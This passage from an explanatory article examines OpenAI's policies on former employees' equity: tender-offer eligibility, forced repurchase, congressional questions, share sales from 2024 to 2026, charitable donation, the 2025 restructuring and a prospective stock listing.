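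All of them wanted a commitment from OpenAI. In early June it had said only that it didn't expect to change how it treated former staff, which Mowshowitz called "not exactly a promise".

### The policy of June 2024

OpenAI went further later that month. It shared a new policy with staff through the software it uses to administer equity, and CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* reported the terms on 24 June:

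- Current and former staff would have the same sales limit. The rule covered "all sellers (current and former service providers)", which includes advisers as well as employees.
- Former employees who worked for competitors would join the official tender offers, on the same terms as other former employees.
- OpenAI would stop using any clause that let it buy people out at fair market value against their wishes, and would rewrite its documents to match.
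- If a tender offer was oversubscribed, current staff would sell first, and former staff might face a "cutback".

The policy did not cover donations of equity to charity, which OpenAI had previously planned to limit to current employees.

The clearest gain was on forced repurchase. The former employee had asked whether OpenAI would ever make people sell at fair market value, and OpenAI now said it would not. Together with the May promise, this covered taking someone's equity with or without payment.

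It was less clear whether OpenAI could still exclude people. It had let in the one group it had kept out of its official tenders, but an equal limit for "all sellers" helps only the people it accepts as sellers. In the passages that CNBC reported, OpenAI did not promise to accept everyone, withdraw the condition that sellers must comply with company policies "as determined by OpenAI", or mention people who had criticised it or refused to sign. Most staff probably took the policy to mean that all former employees could sell, and OpenAI may well have intended that, but it had not made the promise Piper asked for.

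Within weeks, OpenAI decided to include people at rival companies after all, which also weakens its earlier argument that it needed a separate channel to protect sensitive information. It may have planned to disclose less or to rely on confidentiality agreements, but presumably it could have done either before.

### Could OpenAI go back on the policy?

OpenAI announced this policy in a notice, not in a contract with the holders, and a company can usually rewrite its own policies. In *OpenAI fallout*, Mowshowitz (2024) had already raised this problem with the May message to former staff. He believed the message was not legally binding without a new agreement, partly because the former staff had given nothing in return. He added that a company that does not "intend" to enforce a term can change its mind. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes wrote that her exit agreement could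 be changed only in writing signed by both parties, but that OpenAI had released her from parts of it by email.

US courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out as a result. Suppose a former employee passed up a chance to sell because OpenAI had promised never to force a repurchase, and the company then bought them out just before the price rose. They would have a reasonable case because the promise was definite. A critic whom OpenAI excluded from a tender would have a weaker one because OpenAI had never clearly promised not to exclude critics.

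New contract terms would give better protection. OpenAI said it would revise its documents on forced repurchase, but CNBC reported no similar plan for the clause that let the manager choose who took part in tender offers.

### The senators' question

Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 with twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would remove any provisions it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns in public, including the ability "to prevent employees from selling their equity" in tender offers. They asked OpenAI, if it refused, to explain why and to describe the internal protections that would stop it from using those provisions to deter whistleblowers.

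This demand went further than Piper's. If OpenAI no longer had the power to exclude people, nobody would need to prove why the company had used it.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied at the end of July. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, he pledged that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, the same exception it had made in May. He also wrote that "OpenAI has never canceled a current or former employee's vested equity". He added that the company had told staff in May and July that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever they had signed, and had "updated our relevant documents accordingly".

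The senators had asked about selling equity, but Kwon answered about cancelling it. This is odd, because OpenAI had a fairly good answer in the policy it had adopted a month earlier. If Kwon had repeated that policy to Congress, OpenAI would have found it harder to abandon. His remark about updated documents suggests that OpenAI had rewritten its terms on cancellation, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had also revised the forced-repurchase clause.

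Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety commitments of AI companies, called the reply frustrating. The senators had evidently understood that a company can let people keep their equity and still bar them from selling it, and OpenAI had ignored the point. The reply also puzzled him. He thought OpenAI had little to gain from excluding anyone from share sales and presumably never would, because it would look terrible after Altman's statement that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Even a ruthless company, he reasoned, should then want to say plainly that it wouldn't exclude anyone. He thought vagueness might keep former employees a little more afraid, but it also made OpenAI look bad to senators and to critics like him.

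His argument is a good reason to expect few exclusions, but it assumes that the public would find out about them. An excluded critic would have to come forward, and OpenAI could cite a general eligibility rule. The evasive reply may also have been fairly innocent, since company lawyers tend to resist absolute promises and OpenAI may have wanted to remain free to exclude someone who had, say, stolen trade secrets.

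Members of Congress wrote again in August. The law firm Orrick (2024) lists five matters they asked OpenAI's chief executive to address by 22 August. One was the company's letter to the senators about non-disparagement, but none was specifically about tender offers.

### The sales since the policy changed

OpenAI has completed three large sales since June 2024, and former staff took part in the last two and were eligible for the first.

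| Sale | Size | Buyer | Most each person could sell | Reported terms for former staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Up to $1.6 billion | SoftBank | $10 million | Same cap, but current staff first and only $2 million assured |
| October 2025 | About $6.6 billion | Outside investors, including Thrive Capital and SoftBank | $30 million | Same cap; order of priority not reported |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported |

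In the December 2024 sale, OpenAI kept most of its promises. Former staff could sell in the same offer as current staff, with the same $10 million cap and deadline. Those working at competitors could apparently sell too. Goldman (2024) noted that three founders of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, seemed to qualify if they still owned shares. Anthropic would not comment on whether any of its staff were selling.

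The remaining difference was who would bear a shortfall. Holders had $400 million more eligible stock than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If everyone had sold as much as they could, former staff would have absorbed that whole amount, and the effect on each of them would have depended on how much of the stock they held between them. Before counting the $2 million floor:

- If former staff held half the eligible stock, they could have sold 60% of it.
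- If they held a quarter, they could have sold 20%.
- If they held a fifth, they could have sold none.

The smaller the group of former employees, the worse each of them would have done, because fewer people would have shared the same loss.

The $2 million floor for former employees softened this, but OpenAI might have struggled to honour it. Suppose 80 of the 400 eligible holders were former employees and everyone had $5 million to sell. The 320 current employees could have sold $1.6 billion, all that SoftBank had agreed to buy. Paying the 80 former employees $2 million each would have taken another $160 million, so OpenAI would have had to find more money or break one of its two assurances. Many people keep some of their shares, so there may have been no shortfall. OpenAI has not published how much each group sold.

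Even so, this was much better for former staff than the old system. Someone with $5 million of vested equity could previously have sold at most $2 million, usually months after current staff. Now they could expect to sell at least $2 million, and possibly all $5 million. The order of priority also depended only on whether a person still worked at OpenAI, so the company could not use it against a particular critic.

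OpenAI had a business reason to put current staff first. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* explains that companies use these sales partly to keep employees who might otherwise leave because they cannot sell their shares. Buying shares from former employees does not serve that purpose.

The next sale was about four times as large. In August 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that current and former employees planned to sell to a group that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer. By October, more than 600 people had sold about $6.6 billion in stock, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale*. OpenAI had raised the cap to $30 million per person because of strong investor demand, and about 75 people reached it. They received roughly a third of the money, and the others averaged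 about $8 million each.

Allocations' *OpenAI tender offer explained* reports that the $30 million limit applied to every participant, which is consistent with the June 2024 promise. The number of former employees among the sellers and the order of priority are not public. Priority probably mattered less this time, because OpenAI would have had little reason to triple the cap if buyers had been scarce.

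The higher cap also weakened OpenAI's hold over former staff. Under the old $2 million limit, a former employee with $20 million in equity would have needed ten sales at a constant price to sell it all. With a $30 million limit, they could sell it all at once, and OpenAI would then have no equity left to threaten. But both the December 2024 and October 2025 sales were open only to people who had held their equity for at least two years. Someone who joined in 2024 and soon resigned over safety could not have sold in either.

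In August 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that it bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI chose the sellers and also set the limit on how much they could sell, which an outside investor sets when it is the buyer. OpenAI could therefore have prevented any shortfall in what they were able to sell by buying more. The valuation roughly matched the one in its latest funding round, although OpenAI, as the buyer, had an obvious interest in a low price.

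None of these outlets reported that OpenAI had excluded anyone for criticizing it or for refusing to sign. Three sales in 20 months are better evidence than the policy alone that the changes have held, because OpenAI could have excluded critics from each one. But the published accounts of the last two sales give few details, and anyone OpenAI excluded might well stay quiet in the hope of selling next time.

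### Donating equity to charity

For some former employees, giving equity away was as important as selling it. Barnes wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI had not let her donate her equity, put it in a charitable fund or give it to a colleague. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it, and then had to wait for a chance to sell.

Donating shares directly can save a lot of tax. A Californian in the highest bracket pays about 37% on long-term gains, so selling $1 million of equity that cost them nothing leaves about $630,000 to give, before any deduction for the gift. If they donate the shares, the charity can receive the full $1 million.

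OpenAI began letting former staff donate their equity to charity in November 2025, almost a year and a half after leaving them out of its new policy. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* linked the change to the company's restructuring, completed the month before. According to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*, OpenAI's equity team wrote in an email that current and former employees with eligible shares could take part. As with tender offers, OpenAI's eligibility rules determine who benefits.

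### The restructuring of October 2025

In the restructuring, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a more conventional company with ordinary shares. National Law Review reported that current and former employees received about 26% of the new company, roughly the same as the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and slightly less than Microsoft. OpenAI also removed the cap on holders' profits, so former staff stood to lose more if the company forced them to give up their equity.

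Whether OpenAI carried over its old powers is not public. The Aestas agreement was written for units in a holding company, so its clauses would not automatically apply to shares in a corporation. But a corporation can put similar terms in its bylaws or its agreements with shareholders. Former staff may have gained some access to information, because shareholders in a Delaware corporation can normally inspect its books for a proper purpose, though startups often ask employees to waive that right.

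In June 2026 former employees certainly still needed OpenAI's permission to sell their shares. The company's website still had its warning about unauthorised dealers, which said OpenAI intended "to vigorously enforce" its limits on transfers.

### What a stock market listing would do

A stock market listing would largely end OpenAI's control over share sales, because former employees could then sell their shares through a broker without asking the company. Allocations cites a CNBC report that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a listing, which could come in the first half of 2027.

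Former staff would probably still have to wait a little longer to sell. Companies that list usually require existing shareholders to accept a lock-up, commonly 180 days, during which they cannot sell. Aspiriant's *Know what's at stake with your OpenAI equity* warns OpenAI staff that a lock-up could delay their access to the money. A lock-up normally applies to critics and supporters alike, but the company and its banks can sometimes release chosen holders early, so OpenAI may keep some discretion. Shares issued before a listing also tend to carry resale restrictions that the company has to help remove. OpenAI could be slow to do this for a critic, but would risk a lawsuit if it delayed without good reason.

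The prospect of a listing already makes exclusion less costly. Take the former researcher with $5 million in equity and a 5% fear of exclusion. If OpenAI listed at the end of March 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, someone it excluded today could sell in about ten months. At a discount rate of 15% a year and a constant share price, that delay would cost about 11% of the equity's value:

0.05 × 0.11 × $5,000,000 = $27,500.

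The same calculation gave $125,000 for a five-year wait. The lower figure depends on the listing going ahead, and in August CTech still described OpenAI's plans as uncertain. If the company stays private, the expected cost of speaking out will rise again with every year former staff wait.
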